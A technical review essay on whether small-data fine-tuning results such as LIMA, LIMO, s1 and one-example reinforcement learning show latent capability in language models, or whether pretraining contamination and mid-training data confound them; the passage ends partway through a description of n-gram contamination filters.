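# Pretraining contamination and mid-training data as confounds for latent-capability claims

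## The inference from small training sets to latent capability

A latent capability of a large language model is an ability it already has but does not show until someone prompts it well or trains it a little further. Much of the evidence for such abilities comes from small training sets. Researchers fine-tune a finished model on a thousand examples (or a few hundred, or in some experiments a single one), see a large jump in its scores, and conclude that so little data can only have brought out an ability the model already had. But the jump has other possible explanations if the model's earlier training data included the test questions, conversations formatted like the test, or worked solutions to similar problems.

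### What a base model has been through

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model is trained on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) from web pages, books, code and papers, and learns to predict each token from those before it. Mid-training keeps the same objective but switches to a smaller, curated mix, often heavy in mathematics, code, instruction data and reasoning traces (written-out steps leading to an answer, usually generated by another model). Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates answers, a program checks whether each final result is right, and training makes the answers that pass more likely.

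*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion to accustom them to long documents. They then went through SFT, followed by tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally RLVR. The ratio of mid-training to pretraining data varies a lot between developers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tallies the data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and for SmolLM3, another small open model. With the long-document stage included, mid-training used about a fortieth as many tokens as pretraining for Olmo and two-fifths as many for SmolLM3 (3.2 trillion against 8 trillion).

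A base model is one that a developer releases after pretraining, and often after mid-training, but before chat or reasoning fine-tuning. Many current base models have been trained on more than raw web text, despite what the name suggests. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and thinking traces in mid-training to "lay groundwork for post-training". *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, which commonly includes instruction-formatted data (text laid out as a question or request followed by a response).

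Two reports from June 2026 describe opposite approaches to pretraining data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, lists synthetic "SFT-style" data for code, science and general use in the 20-trillion-token pretraining mix, and more of it in a closing long-context phase. NVIDIA still calls the resulting checkpoint "Base". Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 30 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3.55 trillion of mid-training with no data distilled from other models. Microsoft AI also tried to remove AI-generated pages from the sources, and the model began reinforcement learning with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces". Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, compared these two recipes in a conference talk. In *The Base Model is Dead*, Singh (2026) argues that the stage names have become less informative because conversational data and agents'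 action logs can now enter at any stage.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version of the small-set argument. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the team wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other systems on 300 test prompts. They rated its response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of the same base model that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The outside systems were those of April 2023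 and are long obsolete, but this last comparison does not depend on them.

Zhou and colleagues took this as support for what they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for the later stages, teaches it which of its many formats to use with people. They added that, if the hypothesis holds, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model "sufficiently".

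If the superficial alignment hypothesis is true, a small training set should be enough. LIMA's experiment shows that a small set worked, but inferring the hypothesis from that result is an inference to the best explanation, only as strong as the case against rival explanations. An early forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, raised other objections: the hypothesis is vague, nobody has said what counts as "sufficiently", and the evidence includes no benchmark tests. LIMO and s1, two small-data experiments from 2025, answered the last objection by reporting scores on standard mathematics tests. But models may have seen public competition problems during pretraining. LIMA mostly avoided this risk because its researchers wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts themselves, and LLaMA could hardly have seen those before.

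The view is still widespread. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it "a dominant perspective" on what fine-tuning does, and cites thousand-example results as part of its support. Yang (2026) states the view unusually directly in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation from March 2026. Yang reports the s1 result, in which 1,000 questions with reasoning traces turned an existing model into a strong reasoner, and concludes that "reasoning capability must already be latent in the pretrained weights". On this account, the fine-tuning taught the model only to write out, as an explicit chain of thought, reasoning it could already do. Yang also argues that no amount of post-training can elicit what pretraining never supplied. Yang's "must" is a much stronger claim than that of Zhou and colleagues, who had written that their result "strongly supports" the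 hypothesis.

### The inference written out

Spelled out, the argument has these steps:

1. Before the small training set, the model does poorly on some task.
2. After training on the small set, it does well.
3. The small set holds too little information to have taught the ability that the task measures.
4. An ability that the model shows after training, and that the training did not teach, was in its weights already.
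5. So the ability was latent in the model.
6. The model's weights came from pretraining.
7. So pretraining supplied the ability.

Zhou and colleagues and Yang both go all the way to step 7. Many who cite the small-data results need only step 5.

The inference depends mostly on premise 3, which is less obvious than the word "small" makes it sound. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning does not automatically count as elicitation, meaning the bringing out of an ability the model already has, because good enough demonstrations may teach a model behavior it would never have produced by itself. A thousand reasoning traces from a stronger model appear to be demonstrations of that kind. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses toy models to make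 a related point, that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind a whole data set. If a model has only a few candidate rules, one well-chosen example can identify the right one, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how much the model learned from them.

Their proposal is to measure the learning directly. Go through the training examples in order, and before each update record how badly the current model predicts the next answer. From each of these losses subtract the average loss of the finished model on fresh test data, and add up the differences:

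EDL = Σᵢ [ loss of the model before example i, on example i − test loss of the final model ]

The sum, called excess description length, estimates how much generalizable information the training set put into the weights. Random labels give a value near zero because they contain nothing that carries over to new cases. In the toy models, format learning also appears as a brief early effect, distinct from gaining a capability. This distinction is useful here because a model can gain many points in its first few updates merely by learning to put its answer where the grader checks for it.

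Premise 6 fails in Yang's own case. The s1 team started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already instruction-tuned, so "pretrained weights" there means weights produced by all of Alibaba's training, including post-training. The step from 5 to 7 requires a record of which training text produced the capability, and the experiment doesn't include one.

### Three claims and what threatens each

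A small-data result can support three different claims, and papers often conflate them. The *small-set claim* is that the fine-tuning set did not itself teach the ability. The *generality claim* is that the model shows a general ability rather than recall of particular items. The *origin claim* is that the ability arose from predicting ordinary text, without earlier training on task-like data. Step 5 of the argument requires the small-set claim, and also the generality claim if "ability" means more than a stock of remembered answers. Step 7, as most readers understand it, also requires the origin claim.

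Vergara-Browne and colleagues have given the small-set claim a precise form. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : P, given θ, scores at least δ on T }

A prompt, a compressed set of training examples and a small file of weight changes all count as parts of such a program, so prompting and fine-tuning can be compared on one scale. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, the shortest program is small once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute its length exactly, but any working program gives an upper bound, and some of these bounds are surprisingly low. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the unadapted checkpoints scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about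 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The checkpoints came from the end of the first training stage, before the mid-training in which the Olmo developers deliberately added thinking traces, so the small-set claim seems to hold for that model and that score.

However, the definition takes θ as given, regardless of how it was trained. If the weights already store the answers to the test questions, a very short program can extract them, and the measured complexity falls. The small-set claim therefore remains true when test items leak, and is even easier to satisfy, because the model learned the answers before fine-tuning. Deliberate training on similar data also lowers the measured complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that SmolLM3's first-stage checkpoint reached its best GSM8K score only with programs of around 6 gigabytes, whereas after post-training almost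 any program longer than 10,000 bits did about as well as any other. They note that post-training had included GSM8K training data, which may explain part of the reduction.

Leakage mainly undermines the generality claim. If a model's pretraining data included a competition problem and its answer, training on a few hundred examples in the right format may be enough to trigger recall. The model would then be retrieving a memorized answer, and it might fail on a problem written after its training data was collected. Leaked items are also task-like data, so strictly they count against the origin claim as well, but the origin of an ability matters little once it turns out to be recall.

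Instruction data and reasoning traces weaken claims about where a latent capability came from, because earlier training on similar material is an obvious source. The capability may still be general, since a model that has read many worked solutions may well have learned to solve new problems, and a small training set may well bring that ability out. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) observes that instruction data in mid-training resembles the instruction-tuning sets of post-training in structure. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training corpora, adds instruction-like data late in pretraining so that the models "are familiar with the task they are evaluated on". This is sensible for building a fair baseline, but it means that a later jump in performance from a handful of examples could not show what web text alone teaches.

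"Ordinary text" has no clear boundary. Zhou and colleagues could take most of their training set from public forums because people on the web already ask questions and write orderly answers. The origin claim is best read as a matter of degree, with forum threads near one end and machine-generated solutions in a test's own format near the other.

The Microsoft model could support the origin claim, since it learned to reason without starting from reasoning traces and reached 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest. But its reinforcement learning ran for thousands of steps, so it is not evidence about small training sets. A small-data gain on a model with an equally clean history would settle more, and most developers do not publish enough for outsiders to know whether a model's history is clean. *Front-Loading Reasoning* describes the use of reasoning data in mid-training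 as relatively proprietary and less openly characterized, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* lists opaque pretraining data among the things that obscure what reinforcement learning itself contributes. Ettinger and colleagues object that the leading open work on RLVR all builds on models with undisclosed data. They cite contamination as a reason why meaningless rewards can appear to work as well as correct ones, an effect best known from the Qwen models.

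### Why safety evaluators care

Developers use brief fine-tuning to estimate what a model could do if someone misused it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy under which dangerous-capability tests include fine-tuning the model on the capability being tested. Prompting alone cannot provide this estimate because, as Donoway and colleagues stress, a latent capability and an absent one can produce identical scores before any training. But someone with little money and data may be able to unlock a latent capability, whereas teaching an absent one takes more information, and the amount needed is more predictable.

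For a model that is already public, the small-set claim matters most, because people can misuse the model wherever its ability came from. Generality also matters, because a score inflated by leaked test items overstates the danger. The origin claim matters for the next model. An evaluator who attributes an ability to web text when it came from mid-training traces will expect the same ability in models that never saw such traces, and may try to fix the problem in the wrong part of the corpus.

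## What the small-data experiments did and found

Much of the evidence cited for latent reasoning ability comes from three experiments in early 2025. Two fine-tuned a model on roughly a thousand worked solutions, and the third ran reinforcement learning on a single problem. All three mainly used Qwen models, whose training data Alibaba has not published. Current models score far higher, so these experiments are now interesting for the size of the score gains and what could have caused them.

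### Fine-tuning on about a thousand worked solutions

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with written-out solutions. The problems came from public collections, including NuminaMath, past AIME contests and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The team started with tens of millions of candidates and first dropped those that a small Qwen mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 solved too often. Candidate solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several AI models, including R1. The team kept the solutions with clear steps and frequent self-checking, then ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on all the model's weights. These figures come from the 817-example version of the paper; a conference version followed later in 2025.

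The score on AIME 2024 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH's test set, it rose from 79.4% to 94.8%, and the average over ten benchmarks rose from 49.9% to 72.8%. The abstract gives lower starting points, 6.5% for AIME and 59.2% for MATH. Those are the scores of a copy of the same Qwen model that the team had fine-tuned on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions, which lowered both scores.

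Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started from the same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, just over half of them from NuminaMath, and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then filtered for quality, difficulty and variety, which left 1,000 questions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, MATH-500 from 84.0% to 92.6%, and GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, from 49.0% to 56.6%. The team then added "budget forcing", which needs no training. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the stop marker and appends "Wait". This raised the three scores to 56.7%, 93.0% and 59.6%.

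AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the fine-tuning gain in s1 is seven more correct answers. The two teams also report different starting scores for the same model. Ye and colleagues report 16.5%, averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues report 26.7%, based on one answer per problem with the sampling randomness turned off.

These small sets probably didn't teach facts or answers, at least in s1, where the team's own grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces correct. Choosing the examples well made a large difference on AIME, where training on the curated set gave 50.0% and training on 1,000 random traces from the same pool gave 36.7%. It made little difference on MATH-500, where every selection the team tried scored between 90% and 93%, so nearly any thousand traces gave most of the gain.

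LIMO includes a more direct test, in which Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to 500 problems into five grades of quality and trained a separate model on each grade. The model trained on the best solutions averaged 5,290 tokens per response, compared with 230 for the model trained on the worst, and scored about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH-500. Much of what the examples taught seems to be a habit of working at length and checking each step. A model could plausibly learn this habit from a few hundred demonstrations, but the habit would help little unless the model could already carry out the individual steps.

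A training set with few examples can still contain many tokens. If the 817 training solutions were of similar length, the set held about four million tokens, more than five times as many as LIMA's thousand examples.

### What the earlier training contributed

Ye and colleagues attribute their result to the mathematical data that recent models are trained on before fine-tuning. They say Llama 3 was trained on 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning data, twice the size of Llama 2's entire training set. To test their explanation, they used the same 817 examples to fine-tune Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The older model then scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500.

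Those scores are lower than the newer model's scores before it saw any of the 817 examples, so the result depends on earlier training. But the comparison can't show which part of that training matters, because Alibaba changed many things between the two releases. Ye and colleagues credit better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. The newer model may also have had more instruction-formatted text, more machine-written solutions or a different post-training recipe, and its training data may have included the test problems. Alibaba began releasing Qwen1.5 in February 2024, within days of that year's AIME, and released Qwen2.5 in September, which left much more time for the questions and the solutions people posted online to enter the newer model's training data. We would expect each of these differences to raise Qwen2.5's score, so separating their effects would take two models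 that differ in only one of them.

Muennighoff and colleagues' guess is more specific than LIMO's. They suppose the model was "already exposed to large amounts of reasoning data during pretraining" and that fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. If they are right, s1 supports the small-set claim but weakens the origin claim. Yang, a co-author of s1, later treated the latent ability as established.

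To limit leakage, Muennighoff and colleagues removed any training sample that shared an 8-gram (a run of eight consecutive words) with a question in MATH-500, GPQA Diamond or AIME 2024. Ye and colleagues mention no such step in their account of LIMO's data curation, but they did build extra tests from recent Chinese exams to reduce contamination, and their training set had no Chinese problems. The model's score rose from 27.3% to 75.4% on the 2024 national high-school league and from 72.1% to 81.0% on the 2024 college entrance exam. These gains are the best evidence in LIMO for a general ability, but they aren't decisive because the exams date from the same year as Qwen2.5.

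A filter like s1's compares a thousand training samples with the test questions, but it doesn't check the trillions of tokens that the Qwen model had already processed. It can rule out the small set as a source of the answers, but not recall from pretraining. MATH has been public since 2021, and later work found signs that Qwen2.5 had memorized parts of MATH-500. Both teams also used difficulty filters to remove training problems that Qwen models could already solve, which would include any that those models had memorized, but neither team applied such a filter to the test problems.

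Both teams also started from an Instruct model, so the ability could have come from Alibaba's post-training as easily as from pretraining. Alibaba has not disclosed that post-training, which may well have included worked mathematics solutions.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a base model rather than an Instruct model for their main runs. They trained this model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Alibaba had specialized in mathematics, by RLVR on one problem at a time. One of these problems was to find the wind speed that would produce a certain pressure on a sail, given the pressure at a different speed.

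The procedure fills a batch with 128 copies of the problem and has the model write eight answers to each copy. An answer earns a reward of 1 if its final result matches the stored label and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, GRPO, then scores each answer against the others in its group of eight:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely, and the cycle repeats for up to 2,000 steps.

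Training on the best single problem, a geometry question about a circle, raised MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 73.6% and the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on a pool of 1,209 problems that included this one gave 73.6% and 35.9%. The team had found its candidate problems by first training on the whole pool and ranking problems by how much the model's success rate on each varied between epochs. The ranking didn't matter much, because most of the problems they tried individually added about 30 points or more.

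Wang and colleagues describe removing duplicates from the data but don't mention comparing it with the test questions. This hardly matters here, because a single training problem about wind on a sail cannot leak the answers to 500 test questions. The base model could already do every step of the problem except the last, a cube root. The training label is slightly wrong (12.8, where the correct value rounds to 12.7), and the base model gave the better answer in more than half of its samples. Wang and colleagues conclude that one example adds almost no knowledge and that the reasoning ability was already in the base model.

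The first half of that conclusion is hard to dispute, and one-example RLVR is the strongest support for the small-set claim. Although the training set was a single example, each step used 1,024 sampled answers, so a full run used about two million. But the model wrote all of these answers itself, and the only outside information was whether each one matched the label.

As for what the training brought out, the paper's control experiments are more informative than the headline. In one of them the model earned its reward merely for presenting a final answer that the grader could read, right or wrong. On the wind problem this alone took MATH-500 from 36.0% to 65.4%, against 72.8% with the normal reward. So about four-fifths of the gain required no information about correctness. Other controls point the same way:

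- The team removed the reward entirely and kept only the entropy term, a part of the training objective that encourages varied output. After 20 steps the model scored 63.4%.
- With a label so far off that the model never produced it, the score reached 64.4%.
- With the label "4", which is wrong but which the model sometimes guessed, it reached 57.0%.
- With no training at all, but with the wind problem and a model-written solution placed in the prompt, it reached 59.0%. The 7-billion-parameter version went from 51.0% to 75.4% this way, close to the 79.2% it reached through reinforcement learning.

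Before training, the model put its answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH-500 responses, and up to about 40% of them ended in repetition. A second model searched the responses for a correct answer in any position and found one in only 35.8% of them, so the base model often produced no correct answer, boxed or not. Wang and colleagues accept that fixing the format explains much of the improvement. They attribute the rest, 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on the six-benchmark average, to better reasoning. That remainder seems the right figure to cite as evidence that a correctness signal unlocks reasoning. The larger gain from formatting still shows that the model could produce many correct answers once it finished its responses properly, but not whether it worked them out or remembered them.

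Transfer to other subjects bears on that last question. Training on the circle problem raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines worked better still. Stored answers to mathematics tests would not produce gains in biology, but a model that has learned to finish its answers might well improve in every subject. Transfer is therefore weaker evidence for general reasoning than it first appears.

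### Results outside the Qwen family

According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the follow-up to s1, called s1.1, replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and covered several sizes of Qwen model. This varied the teacher and the size of the student, but the same developer had pretrained every student. Wang and colleagues did try their recipe on a Llama model from Meta. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in percent before training, after training on the wind problem alone, and after training on the pool of 1,209.

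| Starting model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 79.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2 | 43.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.8 | 45.8 | 43.2 |

On Llama, the single problem added five points, and the full pool added half as much. Training was unstable, and almost every run got worse before step 200. One example again did as well as many, so Wang and colleagues count the Llama result as a successful replication. But the Qwen result was striking because of its 37-point jump, which did not recur on Llama. Reinforcement learning did little for this Llama model with any amount of data.

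The Llama comparison also has confounds. Meta had already instruction-tuned the model, and only about 2% of its responses fell into repetition, so training had less to fix. The team had also ranked the problems using a Qwen model. The result for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct is perhaps more revealing. Alibaba's post-training had brought that model to 73.4%, almost exactly the score the base version reached after training on one problem, and further training added very little. One-example RLVR apparently reaches a level that the Qwen mathematics models were already prepared to reach.

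### More data keeps helping

If fine-tuning only activated an ability the model already had in full, scores should level off after the first few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx tested this on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024). They chose base models, reasoning that developers have probably tuned instruct models heavily for the same tasks. They fine-tuned the models for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several lookups, using 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each training set allowed. To check for contamination, they also tested the mathematics models on GSM1k, another set of word problems.

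Performance P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant that they fitted to the results. Under such a law each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, 2^(1/b). If b were 5, for example, doubling the data would raise the score by about 15%, whether from 100 examples to 200 or from 5,000 to 10,000. No accuracy can exceed 100%, so the law must break down eventually, but within the range they tested the curves were still rising.

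Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. The early drop in formatting errors seems to fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the later improvement in reasoning and arithmetic does not, and the researchers call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

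They also trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's thousand conversational examples, and a second copy on a thousand worked solutions from GSM8K. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the other copy 46.5%, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained copy's responses 84.4% of the time. Preference judgments, which LIMA relied on, can therefore miss a large difference in ability. The result also counts against the idea that training on any small, well-written set will bring out whatever abilities a model has.

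s1 compared training on all 59,000 traces with training on a selected thousand, but the test could easily have missed a real improvement from the larger set. The full set gave 53.3% on AIME 2024, against 50.0% for the thousand, and with only 30 problems the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. Muennighoff and colleagues also list a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. It scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, well above any version of s1, and 94.3% on MATH-500, barely above s1's 93.0%. Scores on MATH-500 were already close to the maximum, which made a thousand examples look more sufficient than they were.

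When scores keep rising with more examples, the later examples may be teaching something new, or they may be bringing out an existing ability more reliably. Either way, the claim that a model "can do this after a thousand examples" describes one score on one test, and a higher score may need far more data.

### Measuring adaptation in bits

The task-complexity measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues builds this dependence on the target into its definition: each target score has its own shortest program, and so its own price in bits. When a program carries compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them, the model itself does the compressing. Before each update, the current model encodes the next batch of examples, and a batch that it predicts well takes few bits:

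length ≈ script + Σᵢ −log₂ p(batch i | model after batches 1 to i−1)

The sum closely resembles the first half of the excess-description-length formula. The Python script counts towards the total, but standard software libraries do not.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU with a program of about 500 bytes. The scripts for the prompting methods alone take up 463 bytes, so if a prompting method produced this result, its examples took up only a few dozen bytes. A 151-kilobyte program brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 78.4% on GSM8K, and much larger programs hardly improved on that. For instruction following, each model reached its best score with slightly more than 1.25 megabytes. These programs are tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining text. The results also partly address the objection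 from Raghavendra and colleagues, because a model can reach a good score with a small program and still need a much larger one to reach its best score. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its maximum of 67.6% on GSM8K.

Length in bits ignores computing time, so Wang and colleagues' experiment would have an extremely short description. A script, one short problem, the label and a random seed are enough to reproduce the run, including its two million sampled answers.

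In principle, the measure can distinguish a general ability from stored answers, because it uses the expected score over a whole distribution of problems, and memorizing one test set would add almost nothing to performance on grade-school problems in general. In practice, the team estimates that score on a finite public test set, where a recalled answer counts the same as a derived one. Prior exposure can also lower the count if the model has already seen the examples that a program uses for fine-tuning, because it predicts them easily and they compress to almost nothing. Running the same programs on newly written problems would expose recall, because a program that merely triggered it would lose most of its score. The compression effect would remain, since the program would still contain the familiar training examples.

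## Benchmark items in the pretraining corpus

A jump in benchmark score after fine-tuning supports the generality claim only if the model had never seen the test items or had forgotten them beyond recovery.

### How test items get in

Benchmark creators usually post their questions and answers on public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where web crawlers collect them. Contest problems spread more widely, since contestants discuss them on forums and solution sites publish worked answers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) also lists indirect routes. A developer may merge older datasets that already include test items, train on the output of another model trained on them, or keep training an existing model on fresh data. Even benchmarks with restricted access can leak in these ways. The paper also cites older audits, including one in which OpenAI flagged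 over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as potentially contaminated when it evaluated GPT-3.

A test item can share text with a pretraining corpus even if its answer hasn't leaked, because people who write test questions often start from a web page, and the corpus may include the page without the question. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a search of 55 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public web corpus, for 13-word sequences that also appear in a set of test items. Only 2% to 3% of the items had a match, and most matches came from source pages such as WikiHow articles rather than answer keys.

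Training data can contain an exact copy of a test item, a paraphrase of it, or a problem that looks quite different but has the same solution. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) give an example of the third kind in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, is to find the largest excess of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string. A problem in Olmo 3's training data is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes a case of the second. They use "semantic duplicate" for training text that matches a test item in meaning, and "soft contamination" for the presence of such text in a corpus.

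Soft contamination can happen without a leak, because two people can invent the same exercise. Developers also use models to rewrite existing text in bulk, which can produce unintended rewordings of test items. For instance, Olmo 3's fine-tuning data includes a reworded problem from CodeForces, a competitive-programming site, in which Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. The attached solution is wrong because it has Bob help Alice eat as many cakes as possible when he is supposed to stop her, so this text provides the question without a usable answer.

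### How stored answers become a score gain

Suppose that a share c of a benchmark's items leaked into the training data. Let m be the model's accuracy on the leaked items and g its accuracy on the clean ones. Then

accuracy = c·m + (1 − c)·g

Take an invented case in which half the items leaked (c = 0.5) and the model gets 40% of the clean items right. Before fine-tuning it recalls leaked answers unreliably, so m is only 0.5. A few hundred examples in the right format then raise m to 0.9 and leave g where it was:

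before: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.45

after: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

The score rises by 20 points, but the model is no better at questions it had not seen. This is an extreme case, because a better format would normally raise g a little too.

The formula also limits how much recall can explain. If g stays fixed, the gain equals c times the rise in m, and since m can rise by at most 1, c must be at least as large as the gain. One-example RLVR raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by 37.6 points, so recall alone could explain the gain only if at least 37.6% of the test had leaked. A leak that large is conceivable for Qwen2.5, given the results of partial-prompt tests, which check whether a model can finish a test question from its opening words. For recall alone to explain LIMO's 40.6-point gain on AIME 2024, at least 13 of the 30 problems would need to have leaked.

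Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, tested whether fine-tuning can restore the effect of leaked test items after it seems to have faded. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets. The other version was trained without them. The leak raised scores sharply at first, but by the end of the continued pretraining the two versions scored about the same.

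The researchers then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training sets, which contain no test items, using either SFT or GRPO. The gap returned, exceeding 2 points in nearly every case and reaching about 4 at most. After SFT, it appeared only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, a smaller gap also appeared on two tests that had not leaked, GSM-Plus and HumanEval. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into a more general skill. HumanEval is the better evidence for this because it is a separate set of Python problems, while GSM-Plus consists of edited GSM8K questions.

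This result follows the same pattern as the invented example, on a much smaller scale. The study's error bars leave out variation between training runs, and GSM8K's training set, at about 7,500 problems, is not small. Still, the result shows that a base model's normal-looking score does not rule out that the model has stored answers.

A second controlled study gave a rather different result. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch, with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set in the corpus. Models trained with ten copies or fewer solved hardly any more problems than uncontaminated ones, and scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. But even a single copy made nearly all the models much better at predicting the text of the reference solutions.

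Fine-tuning on MATH's training set did not help the models recall the leaked test solutions. When pretraining had included more than ten copies of those solutions, fine-tuning made the models worse at predicting them, though usually better at predicting solutions to altered problems. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that their models were learning something general and forgetting what they had memorized. Model size may explain why this result conflicts with Kocyigit and Yildirim's. A model that can already do some arithmetic may need to remember only a hint or the final number, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' tiny models had to reproduce whole solutions word for word.

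The same difference may explain why studies disagree about rewording. When Schaeffer and colleagues rephrased the MATH problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models' scores fell to roughly zero, the level of clean models. In *LeakScale*, Divyansh Singh (2026) found that the benefit of a leak mostly remained after rewording. He built 2,048 coding tasks, each with four possible values and an arbitrary key that determined the right one, so models could not work out the answer through skill. He then fine-tuned two copies of each model, showing each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. This design compares performance on the same task with and without exposure, which avoids the problem that leaked questions may be easier.

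Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from the chance level of 25%. The gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 on restructured ones. But each rewrite kept the key, so the model only had to link one short string to another. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that links a problem's distinctive details to its answer might also answer a reworded version correctly.

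### What word-matching filters miss

Developers mostly screen a corpus for test items the way the s1 team screened its training samples, by looking for shared n-grams. Details vary, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. Put the test items and the training text into a standard form, for example by removing capitals and punctuation.
2. List every run of n words in each test item. An item of L words has L − n + 1 of them.
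3. Slide a window of n words through each training document and look up every run in the list.
4. Delete the documents or passages that match. Alternatively, keep them, mark the affected test items, and compare scores on marked and unmarked items.

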